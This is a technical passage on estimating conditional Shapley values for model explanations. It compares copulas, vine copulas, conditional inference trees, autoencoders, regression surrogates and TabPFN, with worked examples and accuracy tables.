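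A normal distribution over ten features has only 65 parameters, and the calculations are fast. However, the method is meant for continuous features. An analyst has to convert a categorical feature into columns coded 0 and 1, and the distribution will then generate values such as 0.4 or −0.2 for them. It can also generate negative values for a feature such as income or weight.

### The Gaussian copula

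A copula describes how features depend on each other, separately from how each one is distributed on its own. With a Gaussian copula, Aas and colleagues keep each feature's observed distribution and assume a normal shape only for the dependence:

1. Replace each value with its normal score, the standard normal value that has the same share of the distribution below it. A value larger than 97.5% of the observations becomes 1.96.
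2. Treat the scores as multivariate normal, and draw the unknown ones with the two formulas above.
3. Convert the drawn scores back to the original scale.

With the copula, the draws of a skewed feature are also skewed and stay within its observed range. This does not guarantee better attributions, and in the table above the copula did slightly worse than the plain normal distribution.

Draws based on ranks can be badly off when the target lies beyond the observed data. Suppose the two features again have a correlation of 0.8, and the largest of 100 observed values of *x₁* is 2.5. A target at *x₁* = 5 ranks above all of them, and if the software divides ranks by *n* + 1, its score is about 2.33. The draws of *x₂* then average roughly 1.8, although the correct mean is 4. A target at *x₁* = 50 would have the same rank and therefore get the same draws.

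Aas, Nagler and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining predictive models using Shapley values and non-parametric vine copulas*, point out another weakness. A Gaussian copula makes extreme values of two features less likely to coincide the further out in the tails they are, unless the features are perfectly correlated. In real data, extremes often coincide. In measurements of 4,177 abalones, a kind of sea snail, the animals with the lightest shells are also small in every other respect. When the researchers fixed the shell weight at a low value, the Gaussian copula generated lengths and gut weights far outside the range of the real data.

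### A dependence with zero correlation

The normal distribution and the Gaussian copula can both miss a dependence completely. Suppose *X₁* is standard normal and *X₂* equals *X₁*² − 1 plus very little noise. The model is *f* = *x₂*, and the target is (3, 8). *X₂* is high when *X₁* is far from zero in either direction, so the two features are uncorrelated even though *X₁* almost determines *X₂*.

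With nothing known, the average prediction is 0. Knowing that *x₁* = 3 implies that *X₂* is close to 8, so *v*({1}) is about 8. Knowing *x₂* gives 8 directly. The conditional attributions are therefore

- *x₁*: ½(8 − 0) + ½(8 − 8) = 4
- *x₂*: ½(8 − 0) + ½(8 − 8) = 4

A fitted normal distribution has a covariance of zero here, so the formula for the mean returns 0 whatever the value of *x₁*. This changes *v*({1}) from 8 to 0 and the attributions to 0 and 8. The Gaussian copula gives the same result because converting to normal scores preserves the order of the values. The scores of *X₂* are still equally high on both sides of zero, so their correlation with the scores of *X₁* is also zero.

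The values 0 and 8 are the marginal attributions, so an analyst who asked for conditional attributions gets marginal ones without any warning. Drawing more samples makes the result look more trustworthy because it shrinks the standard error. The normal draws of *X₂* have a standard deviation of about 1.4, so 1,000 of them give an average of 0 with a standard error of about 0.04, although the correct value is 8. Collecting more data only confirms that the correlation is zero. The attributions still add up to the right total, so checking the sum does not reveal the error.

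One symptom is visible in the draws themselves. About a quarter of the normal draws fall below −1, which is practically impossible for *X₂*. The copula's draws do not have even this symptom, because they stay within the observed range. (Gnasso derived a bound on the error that a wrong copula can cause, which "Checking an attribution at a rare point" explains.)

### Vine copulas

A vine copula builds the dependence among many features from copulas for two features at a time. For three features in the order 1-2-3, the joint density is

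$$f_1(x_1)\,f_2(x_2)\,f_3(x_3)\;c_{12}\;c_{23}\;c_{13|2}$$

The first three factors are the features' separate distributions. The factors *c₁₂* and *c₂₃* describe the dependence between neighbours in the order, and *c₁₃|₂* describes any dependence between *x₁* and *x₃* that remains once *x₂* is known. Each pair can have its own form of dependence, such as strong dependence among low values and weak dependence among high ones. Ten features give 45 pairs to model. The usual version assumes that the form of dependence described by a factor like *c₁₃|₂* is the same for every value of *x₂*.

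The order of the features determines which draws are easy. With the order 1-2-3-4, drawing features 3 and 4 given 1 and 2 is easy, but drawing 2 and 3 given 1 and 4 requires computationally intensive numerical integration. In the vine study, Aas and colleagues therefore fit about 256 vines with different orders to cover the 1,024 coalitions of ten features.

They also developed a faster version that weights real observations instead of drawing new values. It joins the target's known values to the values that observation *k* has on the unknown features, and gives the resulting prediction the weight

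$$w_k=\frac{c(u^k_{\bar S},u_S)}{c(u^k_{\bar S})}$$

Here *c* is the fitted copula density, and *u* denotes the feature values converted to ranks between 0 and 1. The weight is high when the observation's values on the unknown features are likely to accompany the target's values on *S*. The method ignores the observation's own values on *S*, which determine the weight in kernel averaging, so it can use observations that are far from the target on the known features.

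To test the vines, the researchers simulated ten features from a Burr distribution, which is skewed and heavy-tailed and has known conditional distributions. They used three strengths of dependence and training sets of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 observations. They ran each combination 50 times, each time drawing new data, training a random forest and explaining 100 predictions.

With 10,000 observations, the weighting version with flexible pair shapes had about 20% of the error of the best earlier method when dependence was strongest, and about 50% when it was weakest. The earlier methods were kernel averaging, the normal distribution, the Gaussian copula and the marginal value. With only 100 observations, the vines had little or no advantage, and some simpler methods had lower error than the flexible ones when dependence was weak.

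The Burr distribution suits vines unusually well, because a vine with the same type of copula for every pair can represent it exactly. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how vines perform on data that violate the assumption of constant pair shapes. The weighting version of the vine method took about ten times as long as the Gaussian copula, and the version with random draws took up to a hundred times as long.

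Vines can handle discrete features, but the calculations become more complicated, and the researchers left the animals' sex out of their abalone analysis. Olsen and colleagues included it and found it was the most important feature for some abalones.

In the zero-correlation example, a vine with a flexible pair shape can represent the curve, but most standard parametric shapes describe only rising or falling relationships. Even the flexible fit is based on little data near the target, because only about three of 1,000 observations have *X₂* above 8.

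### Conditional inference trees

Redelmeier and colleagues wanted a method for data that mix numbers and categories. They fit a separate tree for each coalition, which predicts the unknown features from the known ones:

1. Test whether the unknown features, taken together, are independent of the known ones. If the test does not reject independence, stop.
2. Otherwise, choose the known feature with the strongest evidence of dependence and split the observations on it.
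3. Repeat both steps in each branch.
4. Find the leaf that contains the target. Draw observations from it at random and use their values for the unknown features.

These trees are separate from the model, so the method works for any kind of model. They split where the known features carry information about the unknown ones. If the features are independent, the tree usually makes no split and the draws come from the whole dataset, which gives the marginal value.

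Redelmeier and colleagues simulated 1,000 training observations from correlated normal variables, converted some or all of them into categorical variables, and fitted a linear model. The table shows the average absolute error of the attributions in two of their setups.

| Features | Correlation | Trees | Normal distribution | Marginal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four categorical | 0 | 0.022 | 0.031 | 0.022 |
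| | 0.5 | 0.045 | 0.046 | 0.152 |
| | 0.9 | 0.025 | 0.041 | 0.285 |
| Two categorical, two numeric | 0 | 0.009 | 0.057 | 0.009 |
| | 0.5 | 0.106 | 0.066 | 0.352 |
| | 0.9 | 0.092 | 0.242 | 0.651 |

Redelmeier and colleagues write that the trees always beat the normal distribution on purely categorical data, but in their results the normal distribution is slightly ahead in a few cases with weak correlation. The comparison also puts the normal distribution at a disadvantage, because it requires converting categorical features into yes-or-no columns. Redelmeier and colleagues then added up the columns' attributions, a shortcut that Amoukou and colleagues showed to be inaccurate.

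The trees took 0.08 seconds per prediction in the mixed setup, compared with 5.9 seconds for the normal distribution with 100 draws. But their running time rises steeply with the number of features. When Olsen and colleagues explained 500 predictions with 100 features, using a sample of 1,000 coalitions, the trees took about 41 hours of processor time and the autoencoder about four.

The trees can also fail on the zero-correlation example, because the usual test for two numeric features is for linear association and here there is none. By a rough calculation for 1,000 observations, the tree would make no split in about a quarter of datasets at the lenient significance threshold of 0.5 that Redelmeier and colleagues used, and in about six out of ten at the conventional threshold of 0.05.

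Even when the tree splits, its outer leaves are open-ended. If the target's leaf contains every observation with *x₁* above 2, *X₂* averages about 4.75 in that leaf instead of 8, and the attributions are 2.4 and 5.6 instead of 4 and 4.

### Autoencoders that accept any coalition

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each observation into a short numerical code and reconstructs the observation from the code. Olsen and colleagues use a type that can generate any set of features from the remaining ones. It has three parts:

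- The full encoder turns a complete observation into a probability distribution over codes.
- The masked encoder does the same from the known features alone.
- The decoder turns a code and the known features into a distribution for the unknown features.

During training, the software repeatedly takes a real observation, hides a random set of its features, and adjusts all three parts to increase

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\text{full}}\bigl[\log p(x_{\bar S}\mid z,x_S)\bigr]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{full}\,\|\,\text{masked})$$

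The first term is high when the decoder gives the hidden values a high probability. The second subtracts a measure of how far apart the two encoders' distributions are, so the masked encoder learns to produce suitable codes from incomplete information. After training, generating a case requires only the masked encoder and the decoder.

A single network covers all the coalitions, handles both numerical and categorical features, and can learn from rows with missing values. It assumes little about the shape of the distribution, because combining many codes gives a mixture of many normal distributions, which can approximate any smooth density.

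The network in the ten-feature experiment had 18,724 parameters, yet it did well with 100 observations. Olsen and colleagues attribute this to the 2^*d* ways of hiding features in each row, which multiply the number of training examples. These examples help the network learn how the features relate, but they add no observations in regions that had none.

When there are many features and the software hides each with probability one half, it rarely produces the small and large coalitions that the Shapley formula also uses. With 100 features, between 35 and 65 nearly always remain visible. Olsen and colleagues therefore trained a second version only on the coalitions they were going to use. With 100 features and 10,000 observations, this reduced the average error from 0.101 to 0.050.

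For a target far outside the training data, the network still outputs a distribution for each unknown feature, but training does not constrain that distribution. The reported errors don't measure this problem because the test points came from the same distribution as the training data.

### Generated cases that change the known values

Frye and colleagues had already used a similar autoencoder, but their decoder receives only the code, not the known values. It generates a complete case *x′*, including new values for the features in *S*, and they estimate *v(S)* by averaging *f(x′)*.

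Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, object that the generated cases may not match the target on the features in *S*. They trained such an autoencoder on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. When it completed partly hidden pictures, it also changed the visible parts, including the colour of a truck's cab and one ear of a dog.

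Frye and colleagues' formulas support the objection. If the network had learned the exact conditional distribution, every *x′* would match the target on *S*, and averaging *f(x′)* would be correct. A trained network only approximates that distribution, and they describe no step that restores the known values. Suppose the model is *f* = *x₁* and the target has *x₁* = 3. If the generated values of *x₁* average 2.6, the estimate of *v*({1}) is 2.6, although the correct value is 3.

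It is less clear how much this matters in practice, because Yeh and colleagues show a handful of pictures and do not measure how often or how far the known values change. Photographs are also much harder to reproduce than a table with ten columns.

Frye and colleagues' accuracy figures include any harm from altered values, but do not isolate it. For a model of drug use with ten yes-or-no features, they measured the average squared difference between *f(x)* and the estimate of *v(S)*. The lowest achievable figure was about 0.044, because a few features cannot fully determine the prediction. The marginal value scored 0.063 and the autoencoder 0.054, so the autoencoder removed only about half of the avoidable error. (Their other method, which predicts *v(S)* without generating cases, came close to the minimum and belongs to the next section.)

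The obvious fix is to overwrite the generated values on *S* with the target's before running the model, as step 3 of the common procedure requires. The generated features may still be inconsistent with the restored ones, such as the back of a red truck behind a blue cab. Olsen and colleagues' decoder receives the known values and generates only the unknown ones, so it cannot change the known ones.

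### Confident answers at rare combinations

In the formulas for the normal distribution, the target's values affect the mean but not the covariance, so the draws are as tightly clustered for a target far from the data as for an ordinary one.

In this example, three features have mean 0 and variance 1. The correlation is 0.9 between *x₁* and *x₂*, 0.6 between *x₁* and *x₃*, and 0.4 between *x₂* and *x₃*. For a target with *x₁* = 1 and *x₂* = −1, each value is ordinary on its own, but the combination is very rare because *x₁* − *x₂* is about 4.5 standard deviations from its mean. The table compares the draws of *x₃* for this target with those for a typical target.

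| Known values | Mean of *x₃* | Standard deviation of the draws | Standard error of the mean, 100 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| (1, −1) | 2.00 | 0.73 | 0.34 |

The last column shows the uncertainty from estimating the means and correlations, which is more than three times as large at the rare combination. The draws do not reflect this uncertainty, since their spread is the same in both rows. Even 0.34 is too low unless the relationship stays linear in a region where there may be no observations to check it.

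A more flexible distribution can fail in the opposite way, by relying too much on the target. Yeh and colleagues give an example with three independent standard normal features and the model *f* = 10*x₁* − 10*x₂*, which ignores *x₃*. They estimate the distribution by centring a narrow normal distribution on each observation and averaging these distributions. The target is (3, −3, 10), for which the model predicts 60.

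No other observation has *x₃* near 10, so once *x₃* is known, nearly all of the estimated probability comes from the normal distribution centred on the target. The estimate of *v*({3}) is therefore close to 60 instead of 0. If the estimates for coalitions without *x₃* are accurate, *x₃* receives 30 and the other two features receive 15 each. The correct attributions are 30 each for *x₁* and *x₂* and 0 for *x₃*. In Yeh and colleagues' simulations, *x₃* still received more than the average of the other two with about 1,000 observations, and its share came close to zero only with more than 10,000.

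## Predicting the conditional average by regression

Sampling from a fitted distribution estimates *v(S)* by generating complete cases and averaging their predictions. Regression estimates that average directly. An analyst trains a second model to predict the first model's output from the features in *S*, then evaluates it at the target's values for those features. This requires no hybrid samples and no model of how the features are distributed. But a flexible enough regression can memorise the target point and return the first model's prediction for it, as exact matching does when only the target matches.

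### Why the best guess is the conditional value

Suppose someone knows only the features in *S* and guesses a number *c* for the model's output. The expected squared error of the guess is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(X)-c)^2\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]=\mathrm{Var}\bigl(f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr)+\bigl(v(S)-c\bigr)^2$$

The first term does not depend on *c*, so the best guess is *v(S)*. In the example of the ten flats, one large flat had a predicted rent of 1,200 and four had 1,400. Guessing their average, 1,360, gives a mean squared error of 6,400. Guessing 1,300, the marginal value, gives 10,000. The difference of 3,600 is the square of 60, the gap between 1,300 and the conditional value.

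Any regression trained to minimise squared error therefore estimates *v(S)*. One trained to minimise absolute error would instead estimate the median, which is 1,400 for the large flats.

Regression needs few runs of the original model, because the model runs only once for each training row. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) explained 250 predictions in simulations with eight features. Sampling 250 cases for each coalition took 15,875,000 runs of the model, while regression took 1,000. The regressions are trained on the model's own predictions, so the analyst can also use rows for which nobody recorded the real outcome. But each regression works for only one model, whereas a fitted distribution can be reused for others.

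### A separate regression for each coalition

The simplest design fits a new regression for every coalition:

1. Run the model on all the observations and record its predictions.
2. Keep only the columns for the features in *S*.
3. Train a regression to predict the recorded predictions from those columns.
4. Enter the target's values. The result is the estimate of *v(S)*.

The empty and full coalitions need no regression, so eight features require 254 regressions and fourteen require 16,382.

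Olsen, Glad and colleagues tried linear regression, sums of smooth curves, random forests and several other kinds of regression. Most needed tuning by cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the regression to part of the data and measures its error on the rest. They recommend a regression of the same form as the model being explained, such as a smooth one for a smooth model and a tree-based one for a random forest.

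That advice is a good starting point, but the conditional average can have a different form from the model. In the earlier zero-correlation example, the model is linear, but its average prediction given *x₁* is *x₁*² − 1. At *x₁* = 3, a linear regression on *x₁* returns about 0, as the fitted normal distribution did. Including a squared term in the regression gives about 8, the correct value.

Chen and colleagues object that separately trained models are unrelated to the original one, so their outputs do not really explain it. The objection is fair for earlier methods that trained a model on the recorded outcomes for each subset of features. It does not apply to the procedure above, which fits its regressions to the original model's predictions. If a rent model overprices every flat with a balcony, regressions on its predictions will reflect that mistake, while regressions on actual rents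 will not.

The two kinds of training can agree when the original model is accurate. Frye and colleagues trained a random forest on the recorded outcomes for each of the 1,024 coalitions in their drug-use data, and measured how much each feature improved accuracy. The results matched the original forest's conditional attributions, averaged over the data.

### One surrogate for all coalitions

Frye and colleagues avoid fitting thousands of regressions by training a single neural network, called a surrogate, that accepts any coalition. Training repeats three steps:

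1. Draw an observation and a random coalition.
2. Replace the features outside the coalition with −1, a value that never occurs in the data.
3. Adjust the network to bring its output closer to the model's prediction for the complete observation.

The surrogate cannot see the hidden features, so it cannot match every prediction. Minimising the squared error pushes it towards their average.

On the drug-use data, the surrogate's mean squared error was 0.0441, and the lowest achievable value was 0.0436. By the formula above, the difference is the mean squared error in *v(S)*, so the surrogate's typical error in *v(S)* was about 0.02. The same calculation gives about 0.10 for the autoencoder. But this was an easy test, because all ten features were yes-or-no answers and exact matches were common.

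A special value such as −1 works only if it never occurs in the data. Olsen, Glad and colleagues instead set hidden features to 0 and add a column for each feature that records whether it is hidden. This also lets them use any kind of regression as the surrogate. Suppose the features are a flat's size, whether it has a balcony, and its floor. A flat of 60 square metres on the third floor, without a balcony and with a predicted rent of 1,000, becomes six training rows:

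| Known features | Size | Balcony | Floor | Size hidden | Balcony hidden | Floor hidden | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Balcony | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Floor | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Size, balcony | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Size, floor | 60 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Balcony, floor | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

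The extra columns are needed to distinguish the first row, where the balcony is unknown, from the fourth, where it is known to be absent. The two rows have identical size, balcony and floor entries.

The table grows quickly with the number of features. With 1,000 observations, it has 254,000 rows for eight features and over 65 million for sixteen. For census data with 30,000 observations and fourteen features, it would have had 491 million rows, and the surrogates that needed the full table ran out of memory. Neural networks don't need the full table because they can draw new coalitions at random during training. As with the autoencoder, the extra rows contain no new observations.

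*FastSHAP* (2021) computes *v(S)* with a masked surrogate by default and trains a second network to output the attributions. Any error in the surrogate carries over into what the second network learns.

### A pretrained model that needs no retraining

Olsen and Christensen replace the training step with TabPFN, a neural network that its developers had already trained on more than 100 million synthetic datasets. TabPFN takes a table of examples with known outcomes, called the context, together with new rows, and predicts the outcomes of the new rows in one pass. Its parameters stay the same, so each new coalition requires only a different table.

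They tried it in several forms:

- **Separate:** for each coalition, the context contains only the columns in *S*, with the model's predictions as outcomes.
- **Direct:** the context is always the complete table, and only the target's unknown features are marked as missing.
- **Augmented:** the context contains rows for every coalition, with the hidden features marked as missing.

The direct form is the simplest but was among the least accurate methods in the study. Olsen and Christensen suggest that this is because TabPFN's synthetic training datasets rarely had whole columns missing. The rows in the context are also all complete, so TabPFN would have to infer how the hidden features vary with the known ones, and average over them, without any examples in the context. The augmented form supplies such examples and was much more accurate, which supports this explanation but does not prove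 it.

The augmented form is limited by the size of the context, which Olsen and Christensen capped at 50,000 rows. With eight features, that leaves about 197 rows per coalition, and with fourteen features only about three. They therefore also tried a separate context for each coalition size. For coalitions of four out of eight features, this raises the number to about 714 and made the estimates more accurate. The separate form can use every observation for every coalition and was the most accurate overall, although tree-based regressions did better when the model itself was built from trees. ("Comparing the estimators and choosing one" gives the scores.)

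Where the context has no similar rows, TabPFN's predictions still depend on the assumption that patterns learned from synthetic datasets suit the data at hand, which an analyst cannot easily check.

### A surrogate that memorises the target

Yeh and colleagues proved that a surrogate that minimises its training error completely gives the same estimates as exact matching. This is their Proposition 1, and the proof is short. For a given coalition and given values *x_S*, the surrogate's output *g* affects the training error only through the observations that have those values:

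$$\sum_{i:\,x^i_S=x_S}\bigl(f(x^i)-g\bigr)^2$$

This sum is smallest when *g* is the average prediction over the matching observations, which is the exact-matching estimate. If no other observation shares the target's value for any feature, *g* equals *f(x)* for every coalition. The attributions then become the equal split that Sundararajan and Najmi described.

The collapse requires the target, or an exact duplicate, to be in the training data. At any other target with no exact matches, the training error does not constrain *g*, so the estimate depends on how the surrogate fills the gap between observations. Leaving the target out of the training data stops the surrogate from copying *f(x)* but doesn't supply the missing neighbours.

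Yeh and colleagues illustrate the problem with the previous section's example, where the model predicts 60 for the target (3, −3, 10) and does not use the outlying *x₃*. They measured the ratio of *x₃*'s attribution to the average attribution of the other two features. This ratio should be 0, but it was above 1 with about 1,000 observations. With 100,000 it was still above 1 and was approaching 1, the value that exact matching gives.

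More data would hardly have helped, because a standard normal variable exceeds 10 only about once in 10²³ draws. Even 100,000 observations would contain nothing close to the target's value of *x₃*. The surrogate in this test predicted from the nearest observations, weighted by a Gaussian kernel, rather than with a neural network. When only *x₃* is known, it therefore relies almost entirely on the target's own row. The example shows a weakness of averaging over neighbours that other kinds of regression may not share.

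Linear regression, for instance, does recover in this example as observations are added. When only *x₃* is known, the correct value is 0. With 1,000 other observations, the target's own row raises the estimate to about 5.5, and random variation in the data typically moves it by another 4 in either direction. With 100,000, the target's row raises the estimate by only about 0.06, and random variation moves it by about 0.4. Because a straight line cannot bend to pass through one distant point, the other observations outweigh it.

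Analysts rarely train a surrogate to the lowest possible training error. They usually add regularisation, which penalises complicated fits, or use early stopping, which ends training once the error on held-out data stops falling. Both discourage memorisation, because a surrogate that memorises predicts poorly on new rows. If it copies the prediction of one similar training row, its squared error on new rows is about twice the achievable minimum, since the copied prediction and the new one both vary around *v(S)*.

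Yeh and colleagues concede that a strongly regularised surrogate may not converge to exact matching. Frye and colleagues' results support this. They chose their network's size and learning rate by its error on held-out data. On the abalone measurements, where continuous features make exact matches rare, the network's test error was 0.0200, compared with 0.0293 for the autoencoder and 0.0647 for the marginal value. A network that had only memorised its training rows would be unlikely to do so well.

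Partial memorisation is still common. In Yeh and colleagues' experiment with census data, the surrogate's squared error was 0.0136 on the training data and 0.0278 on the validation data. A gap this large suggests that the surrogate had partly memorised individual rows.

A low held-out error is also weak evidence of accuracy on rare targets, because it is an average over mostly ordinary ones. The amount of regularisation that minimises this error can be wrong for an outlier. When Yeh and colleagues deliberately altered the surrogate in low-density regions, the average attribution to sex fell by more than half, while the validation error changed only from 0.0278 to 0.0277.

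### Unobserved inputs and impossible ones

Yeh and colleagues raise a second objection. A surrogate learns only from the model's predictions for observations in the data, so changing the model elsewhere does not change the surrogate. They argue that the true conditional value does depend on the model's behaviour away from the data, so the surrogate cannot be estimating it.

Whether this is right depends on whether "away from the data" means inputs that could occur but aren't in the dataset or inputs that can never occur.

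The objection is correct for possible inputs. Suppose two standard normal features have a correlation of 0.8, and the model predicts 10 when *x₂* is above 3 and 0 otherwise. For a target with *x₁* = 3, *x₂* has a mean of 2.4 and a standard deviation of 0.6, so it exceeds 3 about 16% of the time and the correct *v*({1}) is about 1.6. But about half of all datasets with 500 observations contain no case with *x₂* above 3. Every training outcome in such a dataset is 0, so the data contain no evidence that the model ever predicts anything else, and an ordinary regression returns 0.

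Sampling from a fitted normal distribution would do better than the regression here. About 16% of the draws would have *x₂* above 3, and running the model on them would produce the predictions of 10. This advantage depends on the fitted distribution being accurate where observations are few. The regression's mistake is an estimation error, because such cases would eventually appear with more data.

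The objection fails for impossible inputs. In the earlier example of one quantity recorded in two units, the two models differed only at inputs that could never occur, and their conditional attributions were the same. A surrogate ignores such differences, as an estimator of the conditional value should.

Yeh and colleagues blur this distinction when they say that the true value should depend on the model "off the data manifold". In their proof that the conditional value is sensitive to rare regions, they change the model at a value that is very unlikely but still possible.

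### What a regression returns beyond the data

Most regressions still give an estimate for a target outside the range of the training data, but different kinds of regression extrapolate differently. In the earlier example, where *f* = *x₁* + *x₂* and the two features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.8, the correct *v*({1}) is 1.8*x₁*. This is 5.4 for a target at *x₁* = 3 and 9 for a target at *x₁* = 5.

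A linear regression uses the same straight line at every value of *x₁*. With enough data, it returns about 5.4 and 9, which is correct because the true relationship is also a straight line. If the relationship changed in a region with few observations, the fitted line would barely change. Suppose *x₂* stops rising and averages 1.6 once *x₁* passes 2. The correct value at *x₁* = 5 is then 6.6, but the line still gives nearly 9 because only about 2% of the observations have *x₁* above 2.

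Beyond its last split, a regression tree always returns the value of its outermost leaf. If the highest split on *x₁* is at 1.5, the tree returns the average prediction of all observations above 1.5. In the original example this is about 3.5, whether the target is at 3, 5 or 50. Random forests and boosted trees also become constant beyond their last split.

The regression tree's estimate is worse than one made by drawing only the unknown feature from a similar tree. The conditional inference trees in the previous section would keep *x₁* at 3 and take only *x₂* from the leaf, where it averages about 1.55, giving an estimate of about 4.55. The regression tree averages complete predictions, so it also replaces the target's *x₁* with the leaf's average of about 1.94.

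This can change the attributions substantially. For a target at (3, 2.4), the prediction is 5.4 and the correct attributions are 3.24 for *x₁* and 2.16 for *x₂*. If the regression trees for both features have their highest split at 1.5, each returns about 3.5. Both features then get 2.7, so the attributions still add up to 5.4 but no longer show that *x₁* contributed more.

Training does little to determine a neural network's output in regions with few training rows. Two surrogates with the same architecture and nearly the same held-out error can therefore give very different estimates for a target at *x₁* = 5, where there are almost no training rows. Many networks are built from piecewise-linear units, so their output continues in a straight line far from the data, but training only weakly constrains the slope of that line.

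Frye and colleagues' objection to hybrid samples also applies to their own surrogate when the input being explained is unusual. The original model is also run on an input unlike its training data in this case, but its output is the prediction that needs explaining. The surrogate adds its own unpredictable outputs for every coalition that includes the unusual values.

The published accuracy tests again provide little evidence about such errors, because Olsen, Glad and colleagues, and later Olsen and Christensen, drew the test points in their main simulations from the same distribution as the training data. A target can also lie outside the data when none of its feature values is extreme, like the rare combination (1, −1) in the previous section. Each single-feature regression then has plenty of data, but the regression on both features has to extrapolate.

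## Comparing the estimators and choosing one

A kernel average, a fitted distribution and a regression can give three different sets of attributions for the same model and target point. Researchers compare such methods with two scores. One measures errors in the attributions but requires knowing the correct ones, so it works only on simulated data. The other works on real data, but it measures errors in *v(S)* combined with variation that no method could remove.

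### Two scores

The score for simulations is the mean absolute error, which averages the absolute difference between estimated and correct attributions over all features and test cases. Most of the errors quoted in earlier sections are mean absolute errors.

For real data, Frye and colleagues proposed a score called MSE_v:

$$\mathrm{MSE}_v=\frac{1}{2^d-2}\sum_{S}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f(x^i)-\hat v(S,x^i)\bigr)^2$$

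The first sum runs over all coalitions except the empty and the full one, and the second over *n* test cases. The score compares each estimate with the model's prediction for the complete case, which is always known. The formula for the best guess in the previous section implies that the score's expected value is the variance that remains in the predictions when only the features in *S* are known, plus the method's squared error. This variance is the same for every method, so, apart from chance, a lower score means more accurate estimates of *v(S)*.

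This split requires test cases that the estimator has not used. Otherwise an estimator that returned *f(x)* for every coalition would get a perfect score of 0, even though its attributions would be equal for all features and therefore uninformative.

In their 2024 comparative study, Olsen and colleagues point out two drawbacks of MSE_v. The first is that the lowest achievable score is unknown, so a score does not show how close a method is to perfect. The gap between two scores is still informative, because the unknown part cancels. On abalone data, the marginal value scored 8.68 and the best method about 1.14. The marginal value's own squared error was therefore at least 7.54, a typical error of at least 2.7 in *v(S)*.

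The second drawback is that the score measures errors in *v(S)* rather than in the attributions. With two features, if the estimates of *v({1})* and *v({2})* are each off by 1, the errors cancel in the attributions when they have the same sign but not when they have opposite signs. MSE_v is the same in both cases.

MSE_v also weights all coalitions equally, unlike the Shapley formula. With ten features, the ten single-feature coalitions get only 1% of the weight in the score, but adding a feature to the empty coalition gets a tenth of the weight in that feature's attribution.

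In the simulations, where Olsen and colleagues could compute both scores, the two ranked the methods similarly but not identically.

### A good average with a bad error

Both scores are averages over test cases, so a method can score best and still be badly wrong at rare points. In the earlier model *f* = *x₁* + *x₂*, where the features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.8, the correct *v*({1}) is 1.8*x₁*. Method A is exact when *x₁* is between −2.5 and 2.5 but constant beyond that, like a regression tree after its last split. Method B is a straight line with a slightly wrong slope, 1.7*x₁*.

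| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance that no method can remove | 0.360 | 0.360 |
| Own squared error | 0.008 | 0.010 |
| Expected MSE_v for this coalition | 0.368 | 0.370 |
| Estimate at *x₁* = 5 (correct value 9) | 4.5 | 8.5 |

Method A gets the better score because only about 1.2% of cases have *x₁* below −2.5 or above 2.5. At *x₁* = 5, its error is nine times method B's.

A test set may also contain no rare cases. If one case in 1,000 is of an unusual type, a test set of 250 has a 78% chance of including none.

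Very large errors at a few points can still raise MSE_v, but more moderate errors, like method A's, are easier to miss. In *Supplement to A Comparative Study of Methods*, Olsen, Glad and colleagues tried polynomial regressions with interactions on the abalone data. MSE_v was 1.31 with polynomials of degree two and 9.31 with degree four, worse than the marginal value's 9.14 on the same data. This is probably because high-degree polynomials swing wildly at the edge of the data.

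### Results on simulated data

The main text of the 2024 study compares about twenty methods. In each simulation, Olsen and colleagues drew 1,000 training cases and 250 test cases with eight normally distributed features. The correlation between neighbouring features was 0, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9, and weaker between features further apart. The models ranged from a linear one to sums of curves with interactions.

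With independent features, the marginal value was among the best methods, as expected. With dependent features, the fitted normal distribution and the Gaussian copula were usually the most accurate, since the data met the assumptions of both. Fitting a separate linear regression for each coalition worked best when the model was linear but poorly when it had interactions.

The regressions improved relative to the other methods as the correlation rose. At a correlation of 0.9, the best of them was often projection pursuit regression, which adds up flexible curves, each applied to a weighted combination of the features. With only 100 training cases, the marginal value became relatively more accurate, because the other methods had too little data to learn the dependence.

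Olsen and colleagues repeated the experiments with the skewed, heavy-tailed Burr distribution. Sampling from a fitted Burr distribution was now the most accurate method, the autoencoder was generally second, and sampling from a normal distribution fell behind.

In 2026, Olsen and Christensen added TabPFN, the pretrained network described in the previous section, to the comparison, using one of the hardest simulations from the earlier study. TabPFN was the most accurate regression method and beat the autoencoder and the conditional inference trees at correlations of 0.5 and 0.9. The normal distribution and copula methods were still more accurate than TabPFN on normal data.

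### Results on five real datasets

Both studies used the same five datasets, with the same training and test cases. Two of the five are versions of the abalone data.

| Dataset | Features | Training cases | Test cases | Model explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, continuous | 7 | 3,133 | 1,044 | Projection pursuit regression |
| Abalone, with sex | 8 | 3,133 | 1,044 | Projection pursuit regression |
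| Diabetes | 10 | 332 | 110 | Linear regression on combined features |
| Red wine quality | 11 | 1,349 | 250 | Random forest |
| Adult (census income) | 14 | 30,000 | 162 | CatBoost, a package for boosted trees |

The next table gives MSE_v for selected methods. The regression methods in it all fit a separate regression for each coalition. The TabPFN row is for the average of eight predictions from a version that its developers also trained on real data.

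| Method | Abalone, continuous | Diabetes | Wine | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal value | 8.679 | 0.196 | 0.145 | 0.041 |
| Kernel averaging | 1.540 | 0.143 | 0.088 | – |
| Normal distribution | 1.349 | 0.127 | 0.118 | – |
| Gaussian copula | 1.223 | 0.127 | 0.107 | – |
| Autoencoder | 1.182 | 0.128 | 0.093 | 0.027 |
| Linear regression | 1.684 | 0.126 | 0.146 | 0.043 |
| Projection pursuit | 1.169 | 0.126 | 0.129 | 0.032 |
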